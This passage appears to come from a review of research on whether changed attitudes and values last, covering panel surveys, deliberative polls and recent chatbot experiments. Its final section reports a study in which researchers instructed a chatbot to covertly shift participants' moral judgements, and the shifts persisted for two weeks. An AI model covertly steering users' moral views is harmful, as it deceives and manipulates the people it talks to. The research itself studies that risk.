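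This weakens the claim that people are blind to their own choices, but the shift in political opinions remains. People who were only being polite to an experimenter had little reason to report a changed opinion on a paper questionnaire a week later, unless they wanted to appear consistent. They may have partly persuaded themselves by arguing, as may the students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. People might also persuade themselves this way when they present an AI writing assistant's arguments as their own.

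### Which new attitudes last

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it is stable and resists change. That definition can't explain why some attitudes last, so researchers look at other properties that might make attitudes strong, such as how certain people are, how much they have thought about the issue and how often they have heard the arguments. Druckman and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure made a message seem more familiar and more accurate, which made people more confident of their view.

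Thinking has a similar effect. Clarkson, Tormala and Leone found in 2011 that people given up to five minutes to think about something became more confident and more extreme in their attitude to it than people given one minute. In a 1954 study by Janis and King, people who argued for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, moved towards it more than people who took no active part. An attitude can become stronger in this way even if nobody supplies new information.

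In the Swedish data, confident people were more likely to correct an altered answer, but their initial confidence did not predict how far their opinions moved afterwards. Certainty may do more to help an attitude resist change than to help it last. The time people spent arguing for an answer they had accepted, which ranged from about half a minute to more than four minutes, also did not predict how far their opinions moved. Giving some reasons may matter while giving more adds little, or the quality of the reasons may matter more than the time spent on them.

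Repetition has the best experimental support of the three, because Druckman and colleagues assigned it at random and it kept opinions in place for three weeks. Without it, most messages fade. Druckman and colleagues review many earlier studies in which the effects of political messages decayed quickly, including a field experiment with advertisements in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments didn't have their new position repeated to them either, and Strandberg and colleagues suggest that family, friends and the news they usually follow may have pulled them back towards their old one. These same influences could help a new view last if they support it. If the woman takes the job and spends her days with people who also moved for work, she will keep hearing reasons for what she did.

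## Studies that follow people's values for years

A person's friends, family and colleagues could sustain a new view for decades. A panel study can show whether they do, which an experiment lasting a few weeks can't. In a panel study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, sometimes over more than thirty years, while those people take jobs, marry and have children.

Because panel studies follow people's real decisions, researchers can't randomly assign how people settle a conflict. Suppose a woman turned down a job for her partner's sake at 25 and still puts people before work at 45. A panel can show that her view has lasted, but not that turning down the job had anything to do with it. Panels also rarely observe people while they are settling a conflict. Interviewers ask about general attitudes, such as whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children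 as a mother who stays at home. The answers reflect how much weight a person gives each value now, whatever led them to weigh the values that way.

### Updating or returning to a baseline

Most people change some of their answers from one interview to the next. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of what these changes mean:

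$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \ \text{(active updating)} \qquad y_t = U + v_t \ \text{(settled dispositions)}$$

Here $y_t$ is a person's answer at interview $t$, and $v_t$ is whatever influenced it that time, such as a conversation, a news story or a misread question. Under active updating, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until something else shifts the answer. Under settled dispositions, each answer starts from a fixed baseline $U$, so a change disappears by the next interview. $U$ plays the same role as the standing inclination in Heckman's regression.

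Telling the models apart takes at least three interviews. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 3 out of 7 in 2008 and 5 in 2010. If she is updating, the best guess for 2012 is 5. If she is varying around a baseline, the best guess is the average of the two, which is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combine these predictions in one equation:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\phi\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\, y_1]$$

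The share $\phi$ is 0.5 if the older answer predicts the third as well as the newer one does, and approaches 1 if only the newer one predicts it. $\beta$ measures how predictable the third answer is overall.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For most questions $\phi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and they found no evidence of updating on 75 of them.

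One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they were all wavering around a baseline, about half would give the new answer again in the third. For example, someone who says yes nine times in ten is as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes. She would repeat her new answer 10% of the time after switching to no and 90% of the time after switching to yes, which averages to half.

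Of the 257 people who switched their answer on abortion, 147 repeated the new answer, 18 more than expected by chance. Kiley and Vaisey count those 18 as evidence of lasting change. This is probably too low, because some people who changed for good would also be among the half expected to repeat themselves. If $x$ people changed for good and half of the other switchers repeated the new answer by chance, then $x + (257-x)/2 = 147$, so $x$ is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. The same correction would roughly double their other estimates, which are below 1% of the sample for most questions and never above 5%. Even with the correction, about six in seven of the people who switched on abortion were wavering.

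*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) is a second analysis of the same questions that makes fuller use of all three answers. If people have settled dispositions, their answers four years apart should be as similar as their answers two years apart, whereas updating makes answers less similar over time. Across 536 cases, each consisting of one question in one group, the settled model fitted better in 71% and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

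A settled disposition in this model need not be a firm conviction. The model also fits someone who answers almost at random around a fixed average, much like the people who kept changing which patient should get a kidney. It requires only that the changes don't build on one another. So if an adult resolves a conflict and feels differently about it afterwards, her answers to general questions will most likely drift back within two years. This is consistent with laboratory findings, where coherence shifts also fade, but much sooner.

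### When adults do change for good

Lasting change was more common in behaviour that other people or physical objects help to maintain. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who expect to see her next week. Changes in Americans' political party also tended to last longer than changes in how liberal or conservative they called themselves, perhaps because party membership is more public.

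Attitudes to gay rights were an exception among moral questions. All six questions on the subject showed updating, in a period when Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some prominent Republicans came out in favour of gay marriage. Attitudes to legalising marijuana also became more favourable across the country, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. So adults can durably revise their view on a moral question when public debate about it changes, which counts against lock-in on that question. The marijuana case suggests that a shift in public opinion is not always enough to make them do so.

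Four years may also be too short to catch slow changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six longer panels from five countries and a model that let each person's answers follow their own upward or downward trend. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 measures, while one with a fixed baseline fitted best for 112. Lersch concluded that people change persistently over their lives, and that the changes depend partly on their earlier experiences. Path dependence would produce this pattern in a panel, but lasting differences between people could produce it too.

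The trends were nonetheless small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that people in Lersch's data changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. A person who kept changing in the same direction at that rate for forty years would move about 0.28 standard deviations, less than the average effect of choosing between two evenly matched options in the laboratory.

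Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, think the argument over whether adults change has distracted researchers from how much they change. They split the variation in answers to 609 questions into three parts. Stable differences between people typically account for 55 to 70% of it, each person's own trend for 3 to 8%, and fluctuation and error for the rest. Leaving out the fluctuation, they calculate the share that comes from personal change:

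$$\omega = \frac{V(C)}{V(C)+V(D)}$$

$V(C)$ is the variation due to personal change, and $V(D)$ is the variation due to stable differences. If change accounts for 6% of the variation and stable differences for 60%, $\omega$ is 6/(6 + 60), or about 9%. The median across all the questions was also about 9%, and the highest value was 26%.

Adulthood could shape more than 9% of a person's values, because the stable differences include everything that happened before the first interview. For a woman who joins a panel at 60, that covers four decades of adult life. When Edelmann and colleagues left out each person's final interview, $\omega$ was usually lower, so longer observation reveals more change. A straight-line trend also misses someone who changes her mind at 40 and changes it back at 50. The revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change*, which considers non-linear change, still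 concludes that change is common but explains little of the difference between people.

### Are young adults more open?

The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less afterwards. The increasing-persistence hypothesis holds that resistance to change builds up gradually throughout life. Krosnick and Alwin tested both in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), using American election surveys that had re-interviewed people between 1956 and 1980. The results favoured the impressionable-years hypothesis, but later work by Penny Visser and Jon Krosnick found that people become easier to persuade again in old age.

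Kiley and Vaisey found a more mixed pattern. Of the 108 questions with any sign of updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger adults updated more on 14 of those, and on a few, including whether most people can be trusted and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, all evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. Older adults updated more on the other eight. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until middle age. This fits the idea that a first encounter with a problem can be formative at any age. The survey's youngest participants were 18, so it would have missed anything that settled earlier.

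Education may matter as well as age. For more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, personal change accounted for a larger share of the variation among people without a college degree than among graduates. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views, which would make it a formative period in its own right. But the comparison can't rule out the possibility that people with settled views are more likely to finish college.

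Young adults might change more just because more happens to them, as they leave home, start work and vote for the first time within a few years. They might also be more sensitive to what happens. *Opening "Openness to Change"* separates these explanations by holding people's exposure to the Watergate scandal constant, and finds that young adults were still more sensitive to it. The more recent *Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years* uses a Dutch panel covering 2008 to 2025 and accounts for each person's risk of unemployment, including how that risk changes over time. In that panel, unemployment increased support for redistribution in early adulthood but not later.

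Neither result shows how long young people keep what they have learned. The best evidence comes from attitudes to the police after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. Keskintürk (2025), in *Generational Imprints*, analysed weekly surveys of about 313,000 non-Hispanic white Americans from before and after the killing. Opinion of the police worsened by 0.36 standard deviations among people aged 18 to 24, 0.18 among those aged 25 to 34, 0.10 among those aged 35 to 49 and 0.05 among those aged 50 and over. The shift faded over the next six months in the older groups but not in the youngest. In a separate survey about how safe people felt with the police, the gap between young and older adults was still there two years later.

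These surveys questioned different people each time, so they track age groups rather than individuals. A smaller panel of 1,912 people supported the finding that the young changed more, but it included only one interview after the killing, so it couldn't show whether individuals kept their new view. The protests also coincided with a pandemic and an election campaign. Still, the comparison between age groups at least compares responses to the same event, and it measures how long the change lasted as well as how large it was.

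Among 18- to 24-year-olds, opinion of the police worsened by 0.58 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.36 for Independents, but by only 0.03 for Republicans. Even at that age, an earlier party allegiance influenced how people's opinions changed. Some of the difference may also have come from young people leaving the Republican party because of what they thought of the police.

Keskintürk (2026), in *Generational Imprinting*, extends the analysis to late 2024 and proposes an explanation. People judge an issue by drawing on the considerations they already have about it. An older person has many, so a new one has to compete with them and soon loses its influence. A younger person has few, so a new one can become her usual way of thinking about the issue, provided it suits the party she already supports. If that is right, the effect of a new consideration depends on how much someone has already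 thought about the issue, and age is only a rough guide to that.

### How stable are basic values?

Opinions about the police or public spending are narrower than the values in Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and benevolence. Researchers usually measure how durable these broader values are by their rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It equals 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

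If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two measurements is 0.6, about 70% of the people who were above the median the first time will be above it the second time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 80%. Imprecise questionnaires lower the observed correlation. If two measurements taken too close together for anyone's values to change would correlate at 0.75, then an observed correlation of 0.6 over several years implies a true stability of 0.6 divided by 0.75, or 0.8.

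Rank order can also stay perfectly stable while everybody changes. *Stability and change in values* (Jin, 2010), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, therefore examined changes in average scores separately. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* measured the values of 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. The students' places relative to one another were fairly stable, with correlations that the study describes as medium to high, but the average importance of some values changed. Benevolence and the desire for pleasure and excitement became less important relative to the students' other values, and power over others and concern for nature became more important. These changes followed the structure of Schwartz's circle, so the students were not answering at random.

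This distinction matters for value conflicts because whether the woman takes the job depends on how she ranks achievement against benevolence, while rank-order stability compares her with other people. She could remain more devoted to her partner than nine in ten of her classmates while everyone in the class, including her, came to care more about success. She might then make a different decision about the job even though her rank in the class hadn't changed. Such shifts in the average continue after adolescence. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a large new study in which people's values shifted in predictable ways as they aged.

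The stability of the students' rankings suggests that many differences in values already exist by 15. A study that starts at 18 may therefore find dispositions that have already settled, and it can't show whether early experiences, parents, inherited temperament or the child's own decisions settled them.

### Commitment without exploration

Identity researchers have looked more directly at how people reach their commitments. In the 1960s the psychologist James Marcia began classifying young people into four identity statuses, based on whether they had explored alternatives in areas such as occupation and beliefs, and whether they had made a commitment.

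| Status | Explored alternatives? | Committed? |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Yes | Yes |
| Moratorium | Still exploring | Not yet |
| Foreclosure | Hardly | Yes |
| Diffusion | Not systematically | No |

A student is in foreclosure if she has always known she will be a doctor, because both her parents are, and has never seriously considered anything else. Unlike the people Chang describes as drifting into law, who may pursue the career without committing to it, she is committed. Foreclosure is the status that most resembles a first resolution taking hold before the person has considered alternatives. It may last because she doesn't know what she is missing, which was enough to keep people close to their first choice in Hoeffler and colleagues' experiments. But it may also collapse, because she has never had to defend medicine against a serious rival, and a good philosophy lecture might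 unsettle her.

Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia (2010), in *Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood*, combined data from 124 studies. In those that followed the same young people over time, an average of 49% kept the same identity status, meaning how they held their commitments, while 36% made a progressive change, broadly towards achievement, and 15% moved the other way.

These averages combine all four statuses. The 49% includes students who stayed undecided and students who had explored and remained committed, so the share who stayed in foreclosure could be well above or below it. Even a precise figure for foreclosure would be hard to interpret, because keeping the same status doesn't mean keeping the same choice. A student who chose medicine with little thought, then left it for her uncle's business with just as little, is still in foreclosure. Another may stay in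 medicine for forty years because it suits her, not because she is locked in. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to give foreclosed and other students the same chance to try an alternative and then compare how many reconsidered.

The strength of young people's commitments seems to change less than their identity status. According to *Stability and Change in Identity Formation Through Adolescence*, average commitment hardly changed during adolescence, and those who were more committed than their peers at one age tended to remain so. Status can change while commitment stays the same, because a student can move from foreclosure to achievement by exploring alternatives and ending up as committed as before. Some students may also change status after only a small change in their answers. Identity can also keep developing while status stays the same. *Change Within Stability* examines this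 development in people who stay in a committed status from early into established adulthood.

### First views and lasting views

Young people seem to change status and opinion more readily than older adults do, at least on some matters, and their changes can also last longer. Both can be true if openness falls with age, but this complicates the idea that first resolutions last.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 10% chance of revising a view each year from 18 to 28, and a 1% chance each year after that. She has about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of still holding her original view at 28. Whatever view she holds at 28 has about a 74% chance ($0.99^{30}$) of lasting to 58, but the view she held at 18 has only about a 26% chance of lasting to that age. She has probably revised her first view by 28, when her yearly chance of revision falls, and the view she holds then is the one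 most likely to last.

This favours leaving young people free to revise their early commitments, which is part of the argument for an open future. It also makes the end of the open period at least as important as its beginning. The timing would vary between conflicts. Someone might settle her politics by 30 but not have to choose between her career and caring for a parent until she is 55. The evidence on ageing parents suggests that her view could still change permanently at that age.

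## Deliberative polls and what remains of them later

When adults in the panel studies changed their answers, they mostly drifted back to their usual ones. But few of them had discussed the issue with people who disagreed and heard the best case for each side. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, gives people that opportunity. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the original questions again.

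Nobody asks the group to reach a consensus. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains that participants give their final answers in confidential questionnaires and never vote by a show of hands, which should reduce the pressure to go along with the crowd. The paper also cites earlier polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

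Many of the questions pit things people care about against each other. For instance, someone may want low-paid workers to earn more but worry that a wage suited to San Francisco would close businesses in a small town. In the framing experiments, people heard one side first and sometimes went on to protect it. In a deliberative poll, they hear both sides before giving a final answer, so their resolutions should last if settling a conflict carefully is what makes a resolution last. But most participants arrive with opinions, so a deliberative poll mainly tests whether people can reopen an earlier resolution and whether the revised one lasts.

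### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them along with a control group of 844, who only filled in questionnaires. Participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of the proposals, most Democrats and most Republicans started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

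Some of the participants' opinions changed a great deal, while the control group's hardly changed. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% afterwards. Democratic support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%.

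Participants' feelings toward the other party also improved. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings rose most among people who had begun with the most extreme opinions on the proposals.

Those people also became more moderate on all 26 divisive proposals. Some of that would have happened anyway, since a person who answers 10 can only give the same answer again or a lower one. But the shift was larger than in the control group on every proposal, so the weekend must have contributed. Evidently, even partisans who held their views as strongly as the scale allowed were not locked into them, at least during the weekend.

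### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report surveying the same people again in July 2020. They combined answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column of the table shows the share of the weekend's shift that remained in July.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share remaining |
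|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The largest shifts mostly disappeared. Nearly all of the shift on health care remained, but it had been small to begin with. Even these shares probably overstate the lasting effect, because the control group's opinions also moved a little over the ten months. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups, the lasting effect on policy views appeared to disappear. A research brief from a Stanford centre, CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, describes the remaining differences from the control group as small but still significant, which is not what the paper reports. The change in feelings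 towards the other party also faded. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary for general readers, says that participants had mostly reverted in both their policy views and these feelings.

People returned to the opinions they had brought to Dallas despite three days of strong counterargument, which suggests that a careful resolution doesn't last just because it was careful. Kiley and Vaisey's model of settled dispositions would predict this return, with the weekend as an unusually large disturbance around a fixed baseline.

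Voting intentions followed a different pattern. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. In the control group the lead was 4 points (44.6% to 40.8%), close to the actual result. 91% of participants said they would vote, compared with 86% of the control group.

A gap that large a year after one weekend could have arisen if people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, leaving more Biden voters among the participants. That probably didn't happen, because Fishkin and colleagues found that the differences between the groups in age, education, party and other characteristics stayed about the same from one survey to the next. But the same comparison shows that, from the start, the participants included about five percentage points fewer Republicans and three points more Democrats than the other group. If everyone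 had voted for their own party, that imbalance alone would have produced 8 of the 24 points by which the two leads differed.

To allow for this, the researchers built a statistical model of how members of the control group intended to vote, based on what they had said in September 2019 about their party, policy views and the two candidates. They then applied the model to the participants. It predicted most of their votes well but underestimated support for Biden among people with moderate scores, especially between 4 and 5. So the weekend probably changed some votes, though fewer than the raw gap suggests.

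Both groups had also lived through a pandemic and a bitter campaign, but these could explain the gap only if participants reacted to them differently from controls. They apparently didn't react differently to the pandemic, since participants and controls with similar policy views rated the federal government's response about the same. The campaign is harder to rule out because it is part of the researchers' own explanation.

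### The case for a civic awakening

Fishkin and colleagues propose that the weekend awakened people's capacities as citizens. They can't observe this "civic awakening" directly, so they treat it as a latent variable and infer it from four measures: how far a person's policy views moved during the weekend, how closely she followed the campaign, whether she thought her political opinions were worth listening to, and whether she knew which party controlled each house of Congress.

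They then estimate how much of the weekend's effect on voting passed through each of these. In the simplest version of the method, attending raises a person's attention to the campaign by $a$, and each unit of attention raises her chance of voting by $b$. If $c'$ is whatever effect the weekend had by other routes, then

$$\text{total effect} = c' + ab$$

By this method, greater attention to the campaign raised the intention to vote by about 2.5 percentage points. The belief that one's opinions were worth hearing added 1.2 points, and political knowledge added 0.9. None of the three clearly affected whether people intended to vote for Biden, but shifts in policy views during the weekend raised support for him by 1.8 points overall and 4.9 points among people with moderate scores. The results were essentially the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with people whose votes they could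 verify.

These effects are small compared with the difference they are meant to explain. Biden's share of the vote was 15 points higher among participants than in the control group, and the one clear route accounts for less than 2 of those points. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the intermediate step and the vote. Nobody randomly assigned people to follow the campaign, and a participant whose sister had started canvassing might, for that reason alone, have followed it more closely and voted. The paper gives July in one place and October in another as the date of the question about following the campaign. If October is right, people answered it in the same survey that asked how they would vote, and deciding to vote may have made them pay attention.

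The result on political knowledge is more persuasive. The Dallas sessions did not cover which party controlled Congress, and participants knew no more about it when they left than when they arrived. Ten months later they knew more than the control group. A fading memory of the weekend couldn't explain that gain, so participants had presumably kept learning on their own.

Participants also seem to have voted more in line with their policy views than the control group did, and this finding is reasonably well supported. Fishkin and colleagues report that the link between views and votes was strongest for the views participants held in July, after most of the reversion. But the coefficients for the extra link (−0.92 for views before the weekend, −0.78 for views just after it and −1.08 for views in July) differ by much less than their margins of error, so the claim that the link grew over time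 isn't well supported.

### A poll on how elections work

A later poll gave a more hopeful result. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform covers a little over 500 people who discussed voting rights and electoral systems in online video groups with an AI-assisted moderator. The researchers questioned them and a control group again about three months later.

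Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% and later fell to 38%, so 8 of the 18 points gained (44%) remained. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other questions.

| Statement | Who | Before | After | Three months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow online voter registration | Republicans | 30% | 48% | 38% | 44% |
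| More chances to register mean more chances for fraud | Republicans | 57% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| Restore voting rights to felons on release from prison | Republicans | 35% | 57% | 48% | 59% |
| Let voters rank candidates in congressional primaries | Republicans | 32% | 40% | 38% | 75% |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | Republicans | 49% | 55% | 50% | 17% |
| My political opinions are worth listening to | Everyone | 65% | 75% | 74% | 90% |

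Fear of fraud is a reason to oppose easier registration, and the first two rows show that it fell and came back by about as much as the opposition did. The theory of coherence shifts would predict that the participants' reasons and verdict move together in this way.

The Stanford group concludes that these changes had significant staying power. For the sample as a whole, every policy change it reports was still significant after three months compared with the control group. That is a real difference from the Dallas poll, but the write-up presents selected findings, so a typical question may have held up less well. The later poll may also look better mainly because the researchers went back after three months instead of ten. If the shifts in the Dallas poll faded by the same proportion each month until July, the 28% that remained on immigration after ten months would imply that 68% had remained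 after three, and the 16% on foreign policy would imply 58%. Both are higher than the 44% that remained on online registration in the later poll.

They may also have chosen an easier subject. Few people have spent years arguing about who should be a state's chief electoral officer, and a participant who goes home with a new view will seldom meet anyone who wants to talk her out of it. Politicians, by contrast, bring up online registration and voter fraud at every election.

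### Polls in Denmark and Hungary

In 2000, during the campaign for Denmark's referendum on joining the euro, 364 people met for a weekend deliberative poll. Researchers questioned them on recruitment, on arrival, at the end and about three months later. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that support for joining rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%. Both sides could gain because almost everyone who had been undecided picked one. For those people, the weekend came close to a first resolution. Nobody seems to have reported separately whether their choices lasted, which would be more relevant here than the averages.

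Andersen and Hansen (2002), in *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*, tracked participants' views on two of the main arguments in the campaign. When recruited, 64% fully agreed or fully disagreed that the euro would damage the Danish welfare state. The figure fell to 45% on arrival and 43% at the end of the weekend, then rose to 57% three months later. Answers about whether the euro would help Danish business followed a similar course, and on both questions participants regained much, but not all, of their earlier certainty.

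Part of both the softening and the return may come from how people answered, if the questions looked different at the event. In the two surveys there, 13 to 17% of participants chose "neither agree nor disagree", compared with only 2 to 6% in the interviews before and after the event, including those with a separate control sample.

Changes of side are harder to explain in that way. On the welfare question, 14% of participants switched between agreeing and disagreeing before the weekend, when they had the briefing material and the campaign but no organised discussion. Another 10% switched during the weekend and 13% in the three months after. So people were at least as ready to change their minds at home as in the discussion groups. Their knowledge of the issue lasted better. Involve reports that participants had learned the arguments they disagreed with as well as those they agreed with,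 and that they had kept their gain in knowledge after three months.

The least encouraging results come from Kaposvár, a town in south-west Hungary. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, describe a deliberative weekend held there in June 2008 on unemployment and the European Union. A year later they interviewed 90 of the participants and 96 people who had been interested in attending but didn't, a better comparison group than people who were never invited. The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17% over the weekend, but was 43% a year later. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then fell to 59%.

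Lengyel and colleagues credit the event with a lasting effect on two of 20 questions. Participants wanted the European Union to distribute a larger share of taxes (10% before, 23% after, 19% a year later), while the comparison group's view barely changed. During the financial crisis, the comparison group turned against open markets, but participants kept their opinion of them. Even these two effects may be due to chance, because the researchers counted any change that would arise by chance less than one time in ten, and 20 questions would produce about two such changes even if the event had no effect. Overall, participants' opinions had changed no more over the year than those of people who did not attend.

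By contrast, opinions became steadier in a Danish study that gave people online information about breast-cancer screening and then had them discuss it (Jensen and Hansen, 2021). For 11 of 14 opinions, answers agreed more closely between the later surveys than between the first two. The last survey came only a month after the discussion, and people may also give steadier answers simply because they have seen the questions before. Still, most people have probably never weighed the benefits of screening against its ethical problems, and the earlier research on constructed preferences suggests that what they learn on a first encounter is more likely to last.

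### Better reasons for the same conclusion

Participants might return to their old opinions but hold them for better reasons. Most polls can't detect this, because they compare answers to the same policy questions. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) offers a measure that can. Members of a group sort 20 to 40 statements about an issue by how much they agree with each, and also say which policies they prefer. The researchers then check, for every pair of members, whether the two agree about policy roughly as much as they agree about the statements.

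Suppose two jurors' agreement is measured on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Before discussion, they score 0.8 on the considerations but only 0.2 on what to do, so something other than their stated reasons must explain why they disagree about what to do. After discussion, they score 0.3 on the considerations and still 0.2 on what to do. Neither has changed her conclusion, but their disagreement now makes sense because it matches what each of them believes and cares about.

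Niemeyer and colleagues' index rose in the great majority of the 19 forums they studied, which included a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. It rose most where the organisers had first spent time building the group and its norms of discussion. Without that preparation, telling members that their decision would directly affect policy could make their reasoning worse on complex issues. The index doesn't measure which conclusions people reach, so it can't establish that deliberation changes reasoning more than conclusions. It does show that reasoning can improve without a change of verdict, and a poll that found complete reversion on every question could have missed such an improvement. The index compares groups before and after a forum, so it doesn't show whether better reasoning lasts a year.

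### After people go home

A verdict and a habit of thinking could easily last for different lengths of time. Reaching a verdict on refugees or the minimum wage carefully does not protect it from later arguments. A habit such as following the news can sustain itself, because each article makes the next one easier to understand. If the woman with the job offer spends a weekend talking it through with friends who take both sides seriously, her answer may not last until the next offer, but she might still ask what the case for the other side is when that offer comes. The habit could matter more for path dependence than the verdict, because it applies to conflicts she has not met yet.

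The polls support only part of this. Interest in politics, knowledge and confidence in one's own opinions lasted after the Dallas poll, and confidence also lasted after the poll on democratic reform. None of these is a habit of weighing both sides. A person can follow a campaign every day through a single channel, and people who believe more strongly that their opinions are worth hearing might even become less willing to revise them. To test whether participants keep weighing both sides, researchers could repeat Niemeyer and colleagues' sorting task a year later, or record what participants choose to read, as Druckman and colleagues did in their study of health insurance.

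After three days of deliberating with strangers, participants also have to hold on to their new opinions among friends who never heard the arguments. A Republican who softened on immigration in Dallas returned, in an election year, to a spouse, colleagues and news channels that had not changed. Fishkin and colleagues expect opinions to revert for this reason, but point out that this does not defeat the original purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to learn what the public would think if it had considered an issue properly.

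The polls don't show whether people revert because of their surroundings or because they have settled dispositions and would have drifted back in any company. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin have proposed a national holiday on which the whole country would deliberate before a presidential election. Researchers could use a smaller version to test the two explanations, inviting some people alone and others with their households or workmates, then comparing the groups a year later. If opinions lasted only among those who had deliberated with the people they live or work with, surroundings would be the main cause of reversion. If both groups drifted back equally, the participants' own dispositions would be the more likely cause.

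## Experiments in which people talk a dilemma over with AI

A person who talks a dilemma over with a chatbot can return to the conversation whenever she likes, unlike participants in a deliberative poll. Two experiments from 2026 tested how long the effects of such a conversation last, and their results seem to conflict. In one, moral judgements that shifted after a five-minute chat still looked different two weeks later. In the other, people's value priorities shifted after a conversation of up to ten minutes but were close to the control group's again by the next task.

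### Five-minute chats about other people's wrongdoing

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teammate passing the ball only to his close friends. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. Four chats were about the scenario. The other four served as the control and were about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

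The researchers had instructed the first chatbot to change the participant's rating without revealing that aim. If someone had rated an act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it raised considerations such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

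| Chatbot's aim | People | Rating before | Just after | 14 to 16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (neutral topic) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and had not moved back two weeks later. The differences between the second and third ratings were well within what chance could produce in both directions, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over those two weeks.

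The shift hardly spread, even to the related question of punishment for the same act. Punishment ratings also moved somewhat in the chatbot's direction just after the chats, but two weeks later they did not differ overall from the control. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because people can also find a pleasant chat about cats convincing.

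### Regression to the mean

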